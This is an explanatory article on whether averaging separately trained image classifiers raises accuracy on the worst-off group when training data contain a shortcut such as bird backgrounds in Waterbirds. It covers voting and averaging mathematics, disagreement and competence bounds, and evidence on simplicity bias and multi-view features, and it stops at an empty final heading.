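# Does averaging independently trained neural networks improve accuracy on the worst-off group when the training data contain a shortcut?

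## Groups, shortcuts and ensembles

Neural networks that classify images often pick up cues that accompany the label in the training data but have nothing to do with what the label means. Researchers call such a cue a spurious feature, or a shortcut. A network that relies on one can score well on ordinary test images and still fail on the small group of images where the cue points to the wrong class. Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions is a simple and popular way to raise accuracy, but it is less obvious whether averaging also helps that small group.

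The usual test case is a set of doctored bird photographs called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of existing photos and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) from landbirds (all the others). In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds are in front of a forest. The remaining 5% of each have the opposite background. A network trained on these images is more likely to predict "waterbird" when the picture contains water, and it often misclassifies a gull in front of bamboo as a landbird. In heat maps from *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the image regions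 that most influenced such a network's predictions tended to be in the background instead of on the bird.

### Groups and two kinds of accuracy

Each image x has a label y and a spurious attribute a, which in Waterbirds is the background. A group g = (y, a) is the set of examples that share the same label and attribute. Waterbirds has two kinds of bird and two kinds of background, which make four groups. A minority group is one that is rare in training because its label usually appears with a different attribute. In Waterbirds, the minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

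A second standard task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The label is hair colour, blond or dark (where "dark" means everything not blond), and the spurious attribute is gender. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the training counts below for Waterbirds, and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) gives those for CelebA.

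| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | Dark-haired man | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Dark-haired woman | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |

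In Waterbirds, both backgrounds are strong clues to the type of bird. In CelebA, only "man" is a strong clue to hair colour, because about 2% of the men are blond, compared with about 24% of the women. A network that labelled every woman blond would get 71,629 training images wrong. The useful shortcut is therefore to label men as not blond, which misclassifies only the blond men.

For a classifier f, the accuracy on one group is the share of that group's examples that f gets right:

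Acc_g(f) = (correct examples in g) / (all examples in g)

Average accuracy weights the groups and adds them up, and worst-group accuracy takes the lowest:

Acc_avg(f) = Σ_g w_g · Acc_g(f), where the weights w_g sum to 1

Acc_wg(f) = min_g Acc_g(f)

Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set, to get enough images of the rare combinations to measure. A plain average over that test set therefore gives the minority groups far more weight than they had in training. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by weighting each group by its share of the training data, while Roder and Schweighofer use the plain average.

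Per-group results in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) show how much the choice of average can change the reported accuracy. After a single training run, the network was right on 99.7% of landbirds on land, 77.8% of landbirds on water, 57.3% of waterbirds on land and 93.6% of waterbirds on water. Its plain average accuracy was 85.8%, but weighting the four group accuracies by each group's share of the training data gives 97.0%. The weighting doesn't affect worst-group accuracy, which was 57.3%.

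A classifier that relied only on the shortcut, the background, would have an average accuracy of 95% under the training weights and 50% under the plain average, and its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

### How far a single network falls short

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the network parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

θ̂ = argmin_θ (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

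Here ℓ is a penalty for predicting the label badly. Groups appear nowhere in the formula. Only 56 of the 4,795 terms in the sum come from waterbirds on land, so a network can misclassify all of these birds and still have a small average loss.

The table compares results for standard training from recent papers with those from 2019. It includes figures from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026). "Perfect correlation" means that the training set contains no minority examples, so every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land.

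| Task | Source | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds | Liu and colleagues | 90.7% | 64.9% |
| Waterbirds | Roder and Schweighofer | 93.6% | 74.9% |
| Waterbirds | Jo and colleagues | 97.3% | 62.6% |
| Waterbirds, perfect correlation | Liu and colleagues | 74.8% | 46.4% |
| Waterbirds, perfect correlation | Roder and Schweighofer | 68.4% | 33.4% |
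| CelebA | Sagawa and colleagues | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Jo and colleagues | 94.9% | 47.7% |

The average accuracies are not strictly comparable because the papers use different weightings. The worst-group accuracies are defined the same way but still range from 60% to 75% on ordinary Waterbirds, so the details of the training recipe evidently matter a good deal.

Perfect correlation makes the task harder, and not only because there are fewer examples. Liu and colleagues point out that, with only two groups in the training data, one could rename the task "tell water from land" without changing any numerical label. Nothing in the images and labels favours the bird over the background, so whatever makes a network use the bird must come from elsewhere, such as earlier training on other photographs.

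A worst-group accuracy of 60% is bad, but it is well above the 0% that a classifier using only the background would get. Training time accounts for part of the difference. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped after one pass through the Waterbirds training images, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, nearly what the background alone would give. After 300 passes, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%, and the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land.

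Getting those 56 right in training did not carry over to new waterbirds on land. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, describe this as memorising, in which a network with enough parameters to fit every training example can follow the shortcut for the majority and fit the exceptions one by one, through patterns that do not generalise. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for where in the network this happens. Switching off up to three channels (the units of a convolutional layer) changed training accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on a minority group, and by about 2 at most on the majority groups. The smallest group usually has the lowest accuracy, but in their network the worst group was landbirds on water, with 35.7%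 test accuracy compared with 57.0% for the much rarer waterbirds on land.

### Averaging over seeds

A seed ensemble consists of M networks, its members, which share their data, architecture and settings and differ only in the random seed. (The literature mostly says "deep ensemble".) Each member m turns an image into a probability for every label, p_m(y|x), and the ensemble takes the mean:

p̄(y|x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(y|x)

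The predicted class is the one with the highest mean. The price is M times the computation, both in training and in use.

The seed determines the random parts of training, which are the initial weights, the order in which images arrive in small batches, and any augmentation (random crops, flips or colour changes). How much is random depends on the training recipe. Sagawa and colleagues started their Waterbirds networks from weights already trained on other images and used no augmentation. Members trained this way begin almost identical, and only the new two-class output layer and the batch order can make them differ.

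Averaging probabilities can give a different prediction from majority voting, in which each ensemble member casts one vote for its top class. Suppose that three members give a gull pictured against bamboo a waterbird probability of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90. The majority vote is landbird, but the mean probability of waterbird is 0.60, so averaging correctly predicts waterbird. Only averaging takes account of how confident each member is, and this can help or hurt. If the bird were actually a landbird and the probabilities were the same, the one confident member would make the average wrong, while the vote would be right.

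An ensemble can only differ from its members if the members differ from each other. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on ordinary held-out data but behave differently in other conditions. Ordinary test accuracy then gives no reason to prefer one of these networks, and something as arbitrary as the seed may determine which one the pipeline returns. D'Amour and colleagues examined this possibility with stress tests, which are evaluations built to expose behaviour that the ordinary test set does not constrain.

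The Waterbirds results are weak evidence of this. Roder and Schweighofer report a spread across five runs of 0.4 points in average accuracy and 3.3 points in worst-group accuracy. Part of the difference may be due to group size, since changing the predictions on a few images moves a small group's accuracy more than a large one's.

### The sceptical argument

There is a short argument that a seed ensemble should do little for the worst group, and it seems convincing at first sight.

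1. Errors on minority groups come from following the shortcut. The network calls the gull a landbird because of the bamboo.
2. Separately trained members follow the same shortcut. They see the same images, have the same architecture and minimise the same loss, and networks trained by gradient descent tend to favour the simplest predictive feature (simplicity bias). A new seed changes none of that.
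3. Averaging cannot repair an error that all members make. With two classes this is plain arithmetic: if every member gives the true label a probability below one half, the mean is below one half as well.
4. So the worst group's errors stay largely intact, even if average accuracy goes up.

The second step has a precedent in a common view of why networks fail in use, which D'Amour and colleagues describe. On this view, the training data conflict with the intended task. The data reward the spurious feature, so any network that does well on them must use it. D'Amour and colleagues explain that this would imply that two identically trained networks should show the same defects.

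Each of the four steps could be only partly true, though. For the first step, Liu and colleagues also trained and tested a network on Waterbirds images with the backgrounds removed to eliminate the shortcut, and worst-group accuracy rose from 64.9% to 85.6%. Error therefore fell from about 35% to about 14%, which suggests that the background accounts for roughly three fifths of the worst-group error. This split is rough because the worst group may differ between the two cases. The remaining error may arise partly because some birds are hard to identify against any background and partly because, as Jo and colleagues note, some Waterbirds images are mislabeled.

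The second step can also hold in part. Two networks may both rely on the background, one slightly more than the other, so that only one of them correctly classifies a gull with a clearly visible bill. The arithmetic of the third step is exact for two classes, but it applies only to images that every member misclassifies.

The number of examples left for step 4 depends on how often the members agree. For example, all members might misclassify the same 30 of 100 waterbirds on land, correctly classify another 60, and disagree on the last 10. The ensemble must then score between 60% and 70% on the group, depending on the averaged predictions for those 10 birds.

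## When averaging can change a wrong answer

Step 3 of the sceptical argument is that averaging cannot repair an error that all members make. This is true with two classes, but a group may also contain images that some members classify correctly and others do not. On those images, an ensemble can be more or less accurate than its average member.

### The chance that a random seed is right

Let q(x) be the share of networks that classify a test image x correctly when we train the same network many times with different seeds. If q(x) is 0 or very nearly 0, we call the image a shared error. If q(x) is clearly between 0 and 1, we call a mistake on the image a seed-dependent error.

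The average of q over a group's images, E[q], is the accuracy to expect from a single network on that group. A majority vote works differently. As the ensemble grows, the share of correct votes on x settles at q(x), so a very large ensemble is right if q(x) is above one half and wrong if it is below. Leaving exact ties aside, its accuracy on the group is P(q > 1/2), the share of images with q above one half, and voting changes accuracy by

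Gain = P(q > 1/2) − E[q]

An image with q = 0.6 contributes +0.4 to the gain, because the vote turns a 60% chance of being right into a certainty. The gain can also be negative, since an image with q = 0.4 contributes −0.4. An image with q = 0 or q = 1 contributes nothing.

Suppose a minority group has 100 images, of which 60 have q = 0, 20 have q = 0.6 and 20 have q = 1. The table shows the expected accuracy of votes of different sizes on this mixed group and on a group in which every image has q = 0.4.

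| Members voting | Mixed group | q = 0.4 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 33.7% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 35.1% | 24.7% |
| Very many | 40.0% | 0% |

In the mixed group, adding members to the vote eventually corrects the errors on the 20 images with q = 0.6, but not the 60 shared errors. The improvement is slow, and five members gain only 1.7 of the possible 8 points. The group with q = 0.4 starts out more accurate and has almost no shared errors, yet voting still makes it much less accurate.

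Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the exact effect of adding two voters. If P_n(q) is the accuracy of a vote among 2n + 1 members on an image with success chance q, then

P_{n+1}(q) − P_n(q) = C(2n+1, n+1) · [q(1 − q)]^(n+1) · (2q − 1)

where C(2n+1, n+1) is the number of ways to choose n + 1 members out of 2n + 1. Two extra votes change the outcome only if the existing majority is a majority of one and both newcomers vote against it. The factor 2q − 1 sets the direction, which is up for q above one half and down for q below. With q = 0.6 and n = 0, the formula gives 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, so three voters are right 64.8% of the time. Liu has repeated calls to one randomised predictor in mind, such as a language model, but the mathematics also fits separate seeds, since each new seed is an independent draw with the same q on a given image. If a coin toss settles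 ties, an even number of voters is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it, so a vote between two networks is no better than one network.

Condorcet showed in 1785 that a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict if each juror is right independently and with the same probability, above one half. A single network scoring above 50% on a group is not enough for this result to apply, because q varies from image to image, which makes the members' errors overlap. In the mixed group above, a single network is wrong on 68% of the images. If two networks' errors were unrelated across the group, both would be wrong on about 46% (0.68 squared). In fact, both are wrong on 63%, because they always get the same 60 images wrong.

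Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on one group falls. Liu uses a population in which three fifths of the items have q = 0.8 and two fifths have q = 0.3. Suppose the items with q = 0.3 are the minority group. With one, three and five voters, accuracy on that group is 30.0%, 21.6% and 16.3%, while overall accuracy is 60.0%, 62.4% and 63.0%. With more voters, overall accuracy falls back towards 60%, as accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero on the minority. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) derives the same rise and fall for language models that vote on a mixture of easy and hard queries. Liu reports that GPT-3.5 showed this pattern in that paper's experiments on multiple-choice physics questions.

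The accuracy of a small ensemble is a poor guide to the accuracy of a large one. Liu proves that J runs on each item are enough to calculate the expected accuracy of votes with up to J members, but in general not of larger votes, however many items one tests. With five trained networks, one can therefore estimate how well votes of three and five do on waterbirds on land, but generally cannot tell whether a vote of fifty would do better or worse.

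Because worst-group accuracy is a minimum, an ensemble can beat its members' worst-group accuracy without improving on the average member in any group. Suppose one network scores 60% on landbirds on water and 70% on waterbirds on land, and a network trained from another seed scores the reverse. Each has a worst-group accuracy of 60%, but their mean accuracy on each group is 65%. An ensemble that scored 65% on both groups would beat its members' worst-group accuracy by five points while only matching their mean on each group. Comparing accuracy separately for each group avoids this problem.

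### Averaging probabilities instead of votes

Seed ensembles normally average probabilities rather than count votes, so the result for votes needs some adjustment. Averaging still cannot correct an error that every network makes, because if they all give the correct class a probability below one half, the mean is below one half too.

Unequal weights make no difference as long as they are non-negative and sum to one, because a weighted mean cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities doesn't help either, since a probability below one half has negative log-odds and the mean of negative numbers is negative. By the same reasoning, an ensemble cannot misclassify an image that every member classifies correctly. The proof requires two classes. With three or more, members can choose different wrong classes, and the true class may still have the highest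 average.

If only one member is correct, the ensemble may still be wrong. For the ensemble to be correct, even when that member gives the true class a probability of 1, the others must give it an average probability above 0.25 in an ensemble of three, 0.375 in an ensemble of five and 0.444 in an ensemble of ten. In a larger ensemble, one correct member can therefore change a wrong answer only when the others were nearly right.

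Averaging and voting can give different answers when members differ in confidence, as with the gull to which three members gave waterbird probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90. A very large averaging ensemble classifies an image x correctly when μ(x), the mean probability of the true class over seeds, exceeds 1/2, so its accuracy on a group is P(μ > 1/2) over that group's images. Averaging can correct the prediction for an image that only a third of the members get right, provided that those members are much more confident than the rest. It can also reduce accuracy if the members that rely on the background are the confident ones.

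*Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) proves that, under some regularity conditions, expected accuracy on an image eventually improves with each new member if an infinitely large ensemble would classify the image correctly, and eventually gets worse if it would choose a wrong class. The result also covers voting, because a vote is an average of zeros and ones.

One example uses skin images that show either a melanoma or a benign keratosis. The ensemble members all came from one network through dropout, which switches off a different random set of units for each prediction. Accuracy over the whole test set did not steadily rise or fall as the ensemble grew. It rose on the images that the limiting ensemble, the one approached as members are added, got right, and fell on the images it got wrong. Nobody can sort new images this way in advance, and a real minority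 group will usually contain both kinds, so the net effect on the group's accuracy depends on how many of each it contains.

Accuracy behaves like this because it counts each prediction as either right or wrong. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is −log of the probability given to the true class, so it is a convex function of that probability. Mattei and Garreau prove that for convex losses, the expected loss on each image never rises as the ensemble grows, so the result holds in every group.

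Averaging can thus improve a group's loss while sharply reducing its accuracy. Suppose that, on every image in a group, 40% of the networks give the true class a probability of 0.6 and the other 60% give it 0.3. A single network has an expected cross-entropy of 0.93 and an expected accuracy of 40%. A very large ensemble gives the true class a probability of 0.42, which lowers the cross-entropy to 0.87 but also lowers the accuracy to zero.

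### Squared error, group by group

For squared error, the gain from averaging has an exact formula. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for networks that output a number. If the target is t, member m outputs p_m and the mean output is p̄, then

(t − p̄)² = (1/M) Σ_m (t − p_m)² − (1/M) Σ_m (p_m − p̄)²

The left side is the ensemble's squared error. The right side is the members' average squared error minus the variance of their outputs around their own mean, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. The formula follows from writing t − p_m as (t − p̄) + (p̄ − p_m), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

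For the gull with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90, the target is 1. The members' average squared error is 0.205 and the ambiguity is 0.045, which leaves 0.160 for the ensemble. Since the formula holds for each image, one can average it over any group g:

Error_g(ensemble) = mean Error_g(members) − A_g

Here A_g is the average ambiguity in the group. It is never negative, so averaging cannot push the squared error on any group above the average squared error of the individual networks. But it may help little. Krogh and Vedelsby explain that strongly biased networks have little ambiguity, because they compute nearly the same function and agree even on inputs far from the training data. The sceptic expects the same agreement on minority images. If three networks all give a gull against bamboo a waterbird probability of 0.1, the squared error is 0.81 and averaging does not reduce it.

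Ambiguity does not include t, so one can measure it on unlabelled images. This is less useful for studying worst-group accuracy, because identifying an image's group requires both its label and its background.

Averaging can lower the squared error without changing any predictions. If three members give the true class outputs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, their average squared error is 0.553 and the ensemble's is 0.538, but the ensemble is still wrong. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend the exact decomposition to cross-entropy and several other losses. Right-or-wrong error has no such additive decomposition, and they find that the effect of diversity on it depends on the distribution of the labels. With two classes and a majority vote, this is because disagreement on an image helps when the majority is right, since the vote overrules the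 members that are wrong, and hurts when the majority is wrong.

### Disagreement and competence

The disagreement between two members (also called churn) is the share of examples on which they predict different classes. With two classes, two random seeds disagree on x with probability 2q(1 − q), so the expected disagreement in a group is

D_g = E[2q(1 − q)]

In the mixed group of 100 images, only the 20 with q = 0.6 contribute to disagreement, so D_g is 9.6%. Disagreement alone doesn't show whether voting will raise or lower accuracy. D_g is 48% whether every image in a group has q = 0.6 or every image has q = 0.4, but a vote among many networks raises accuracy to 100% in the first group and lowers it to zero in the second.

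Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, set out to say when disagreement pays off. They define two ratios:

Improvement rate = (mean member error − vote error) / mean member error

Disagreement-error ratio = disagreement / mean member error

For two classes, they prove that

disagreement-error ratio − 1 ≤ improvement rate ≤ disagreement-error ratio

The upper bound needs no special assumptions and is useful for minority groups. Multiplying both sides by the mean error shows that a majority vote cannot gain more percentage points than the members' disagreement rate. If the members disagree on 3% of waterbirds on land, voting can add at most 3 points there. In the mixed group, the limit is 9.6 points and the eventual gain is 8.

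The lower bound is less help where it matters most. The disagreement-error ratio in a two-class group cannot exceed twice the average member's accuracy, so when members get less than half of the group right, the ratio is below 1 and the lower bound is negative. It also depends on a condition that Theisen and colleagues call competence. Let W be the share of members that are wrong on an image, which is 1 − q. An ensemble is competent if, for every t from 0 to 1/2,

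P(t ≤ W < 1/2) ≥ P(1/2 ≤ W ≤ 1 − t)

The left side counts narrow wins, images on which most members are right but at least a share t of them is wrong. The right side counts narrow losses, images on which at least half are wrong but at least a share t is right. Narrow wins must therefore be at least as common as narrow losses for every t. Theisen and colleagues prove that the vote of a competent ensemble makes no more errors than its average member does. Each narrow loss lowers the vote's accuracy relative to the average member's, because the vote discards the members that were right, but competence guarantees enough narrow wins to make up for it.

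Competence is sufficient but not necessary. The mixed group fails the test at t = 0 because a majority of members is right on only 40 of its 100 images, yet voting still improves its accuracy. The other 60 images make the group fail the test, but voting can't reduce accuracy on them because every member already gets them wrong.

A competent ensemble can still do worse than its members on a particular group, because competence counts images over the whole dataset, and narrow wins in a large group can make up for narrow losses in a small one. Suppose 950 of 1,000 images belong to the majority groups and 50 to a minority group. Every member is right on 850 of the majority images, 60% of members are right on each of the other 100, and 40% are right on each minority image. The ensemble is competent because it has 100 narrow wins and 50 narrow losses, all by the same margin. A vote among very many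 members raises average accuracy from 93% to 95% and accuracy on the majority groups from 95.8% to 100%, but it lowers accuracy on the minority group from 40% to zero.

*How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) uses an even simpler ensemble, in which three quarters of the members always predict class 1 and the rest always predict class 2. If each class makes up half of the data, this ensemble passes the competence test. The vote is right on half of the data, the same as the average member, but voting raises accuracy on class 1 from 75% to 100% and lowers accuracy on class 2 from 25% to zero.

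Theisen and colleagues also construct a case that more closely resembles a shortcut. Slightly fewer than half of the members are perfect, and all the others fail on the same small slice of the data. If 49% are perfect and the slice is 5% of the data, the average member's error is 2.55%, but the vote fails on the whole slice, so its error is 5%. This could represent a training recipe under which 51% of seeds produce networks that rely on the background and 49% produce networks that rely on the bird. If the shares were reversed, the vote would be right on every image. This ensemble is not competent, but it would become competent if we added enough majority-group images that the vote gets right by a narrow margin, and the vote would still fail on the slice.

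Theisen and colleagues call such ensembles pathological and rare in practice, and their measurements give this some support. They tested neural networks, random forests and other classifiers on held-out data and found that competence held in nearly all cases, including on artificially corrupted versions of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. The exceptions were slight violations on two of seven language tasks with ensembles of BERT, an early language model, and the small test sets may explain them. But each check covered a whole test set, and the examples above show that such a check can miss a group in which the vote does harm. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles (2024)* gives a practical reason to check groups separately, because it found that ensembling benefited groups unequally on tasks where the members' predictive diversity differed a lot between groups.

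In the same experiments, networks that fit their training data perfectly tended to have much lower disagreement-error ratios than networks that did not, and voting improved them less. The ratio was below 1 on every task for the BERT ensembles, which started from pretrained weights and then trained on small datasets. The Waterbirds networks of Sagawa and colleagues also started from pretrained weights and fit every training image by the end of training, so the members of a plain ensemble may not disagree much, which would limit what averaging can change.

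## Whether separately trained networks learn the same shortcut

Step 2 of the sceptical argument is that separately trained networks rely on the same shortcut. If this is strictly true, q is close to zero on every image where the shortcut indicates the wrong class, and averaging cannot help on those images. The clearest evidence comes from artificial data, because researchers who build the features can check which ones a trained network uses.

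### Simple and complex features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. A classifier that looks only at colour uses a very simple rule and fails only on polar bears. A classifier that recognises shape could be almost always right but needs a more complicated rule. Because of simplicity bias, gradient descent tends to produce the colour classifier anyway.

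Shah and colleagues measure how simple a feature is by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. In their main dataset, each example has 50 features, each a single number. The first is linear, with positive examples between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut at zero separates them. The other 49 are "slabs", in which the two classes alternate along the line. A 5-slab has five alternating regions and needs four cuts, and a 7-slab needs six. Every feature predicts the label perfectly by itself, so a network could use any or all of them.

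Shah and colleagues scramble features to find out which ones a trained network uses. They replace a feature's value in each example with the value from another example drawn at random, which breaks the feature's link to the label but leaves its range of values unchanged. They then measure how well the network's scores still rank positive examples above negative ones, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1.00 for a perfect ranking and 0.50 for chance.

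| Data | Networks | AUC with the simple feature scrambled | AUC with the complex features scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear feature and many 5-slabs | Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab and many 7-slabs | Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A handwritten digit stacked on a photo | Four standard image networks | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

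The networks relied entirely on the simple feature. In the third dataset, the digit (0 or 1) and the photo (a car or a truck) both indicate the class. One of the four image networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photos alone, but none of the four used the photos when the digit was present. The same kinds of network could also learn the slabs, reaching 100% accuracy when Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature. Changing the optimiser, the activation function or the scale of the random initial weights did not change the networks' reliance on the simple feature.

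Shah and colleagues also prove that this happens in a simplified setting. The label y is +1 or −1, the sign ε is +1 or −1 at random, and an example has d coordinates:

x₁ = y (linear)

x₂ = ε(y + 1)/2 (3-slab)

x₃, …, x_d = random noise

Negative examples therefore have x₂ = 0, while positive examples have x₂ = 1 or x₂ = −1 equally often. Either coordinate is enough to classify every example. The network has one hidden layer with k units:

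f(x) = Σ_j v_j · ReLU(Σ_i w_ij x_i)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output weights v_j stay fixed at ±1/√k, and training changes only the first-layer weights w_ij. Theorem 1 shows that after a fixed number of gradient steps on large batches, the weights on the linear coordinate have size close to 2/√k, while those on the slab are smaller by a factor of roughly √d. The network classifies new examples almost perfectly but barely uses the slab. The probability of this outcome approaches 1 as d grows, so in high dimensions almost every seed leads to the same feature.

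The linear coordinate gains its advantage in the first few training steps. When there are many noise coordinates, x₁ and x₂ have little effect on whether a hidden unit is active at the start. The initial update to a feature's weight is then roughly proportional to the average product of that feature and the label. This average is 1 for the linear coordinate and 0 for the slab coordinate, where the +1s and −1s of the positive examples cancel. The network soon separates the classes using the linear coordinate, which leaves little loss that could make it learn the slab.

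The theorem covers only a small network with fixed output weights, trained for a short time. Its data contain no minority examples, because the linear coordinate always predicts the label correctly.

### Ensembles on artificial data

Shah and colleagues then trained seed ensembles on two datasets. In the first, every feature was a 5-slab, so all the features were equally simple and equally predictive. The training set was small enough for each network to overfit, and a single network classified about 75% of new examples correctly. Networks from different seeds relied on different features. An ensemble of five networks raised accuracy by about 15 points, and an ensemble of ten raised it by about 20.

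The second dataset had one noisy linear feature and many noiseless 7-slabs. In half of the examples, the linear feature had a random value near zero, regardless of the label. The best threshold on this feature classifies all of the clean examples and half of the noisy ones correctly, for an accuracy of 75%, whereas a network that used a slab could reach 100%. Every network relied on the linear feature, and they all misclassified the same examples. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks stayed at 75%.

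The misclassified quarter is much like a minority group, because the simple cue points to the wrong class for these examples. Networks that follow the cue misclassify almost all of them, both individually and as an ensemble, so every step of the sceptical argument holds here.

The second result is open to doubt because the training set may have been too small for networks to learn the 7-slabs. A related experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. With 40,000 training examples, networks trained on the slabs alone reached about 100% accuracy. Networks trained on the slabs and a linear feature with 10% noise scored 94–95%, about the most that the linear feature alone allows, and dropped to chance when Shah and colleagues scrambled that feature. These were the best results from a search over 180 combinations of training settings.

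Experiments on artificial data can show that networks sometimes share a shortcut completely, and that the relative simplicity of the features is enough to cause this, but not how common it is in photographs. Nobody knows how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate forests from lakes, or gulls from woodpeckers, and a photo does not divide cleanly into independent features. Shah and colleagues present their claim beyond artificial data as a conjecture. On Waterbirds, standard networks do far better on the worst group than they could by using the background alone, so they do not rely completely on the shortcut.

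### The same cue from every seed

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) used more realistic images. They built training sets in which several cues always agree. In one set, made up of simple shapes, all images of a class share the same colour, shape, size and orientation category, so any one of these four cues is enough to classify the training images. They then tested the networks on images in which the cues conflict, and measured how often the predictions matched each cue. With three classes, the predictions of a network that uses only colour match colour 100% of the time and each other cue 33.3% of the time.

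Scimeca and colleagues trained three architectures from ten random initialisations each. On images of shapes, colour dominated in all of them, and their predictions matched it nearly 100% of the time. Two architectures used almost nothing else, while the third also relied somewhat on size, shape and orientation. On photographs of faces, all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. When the researchers removed the dominant cue from the comparison, the next one took its place (size for the shapes and gender for the faces).

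To estimate how complex each cue is, they looked for the smallest network that could fit labels based on that cue alone. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The order matches the order in which networks relied on the cues. Scimeca and colleagues explain this with a bound from earlier theoretical work on how often random weights produce a given function f:

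P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. The bound falls exponentially as the description gets longer, so most settings of the weights that fit the training data should correspond to simple cues. Training does not draw weights at random, but a second experiment also suggests that networks favour simple cues. Scimeca and colleagues took networks that relied on a particular cue, perturbed their weights and retrained them on data in which all the cues agreed. Networks that had relied on colour went back to colour even after large perturbations, while those that had relied on shape, size or orientation drifted towards colour.

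These results are good evidence that the seed rarely changes which cue a network relies on most, but weaker evidence that networks make the same errors. On the faces, none of the three cues fully explained the predictions, and two networks that rank the cues the same way can still weigh them differently and so disagree on some images. The cues were also perfectly correlated in the training sets, unlike in ordinary Waterbirds.

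### Data with several features that work

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) observe that ten networks that differ only in their random seeds can have nearly identical accuracy, yet averaging them gives clearly better accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, standard image networks averaged 71.7% individually, and an ensemble of ten reached 76.9%. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the networks must have learned different features.

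They propose that ordinary images have a "multi-view" structure, in which any one of several features is enough to identify the class. One can recognise a car by its wheels, headlights or windows, but a photo taken from the front may not show the wheels. In their example, each class has two features. Both appear in 80% of the images, only the first in 10%, and only the second in 10%.

The network learns whichever of the two features its random initial weights favour, which is enough to classify 90% of the training images correctly. Those images then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network the other feature, so it memorises them. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training images and about 90% on new ones. A network trained from another seed may learn the other feature, and an ensemble of several networks covers both.

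Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer convolutional networks and a large number of classes. If μ is the share of images in which one of the two features is missing or very weak, a single network's error is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, and the ensemble's error is at most 0.001μ. The number of networks needed grows very slowly with the number of classes.

The experiments support the multi-view account less directly than the theorem does. Heat maps for ten networks highlight different parts of the same cars. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained new networks on the output of an intermediate layer of an existing network. When they kept only an eighth of that layer's channels, a single network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but the ensemble's fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%, which suggests that the layer's information was highly redundant. On artificial data drawn from Gaussian (bell-shaped)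 distributions, which lack multi-view structure, ensembles did about as well as single networks or slightly worse.

Accuracy varied more between seeds in the Gaussian experiments (a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.0 points) than on CIFAR-100 (0.1 to 0.4 points), although averaging helped only on CIFAR-100. The difference between networks' accuracies doesn't show whether they fail on the same images. The spread in worst-group accuracy across Waterbirds runs therefore poorly predicts how much an ensemble would gain.

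### When the seed decides

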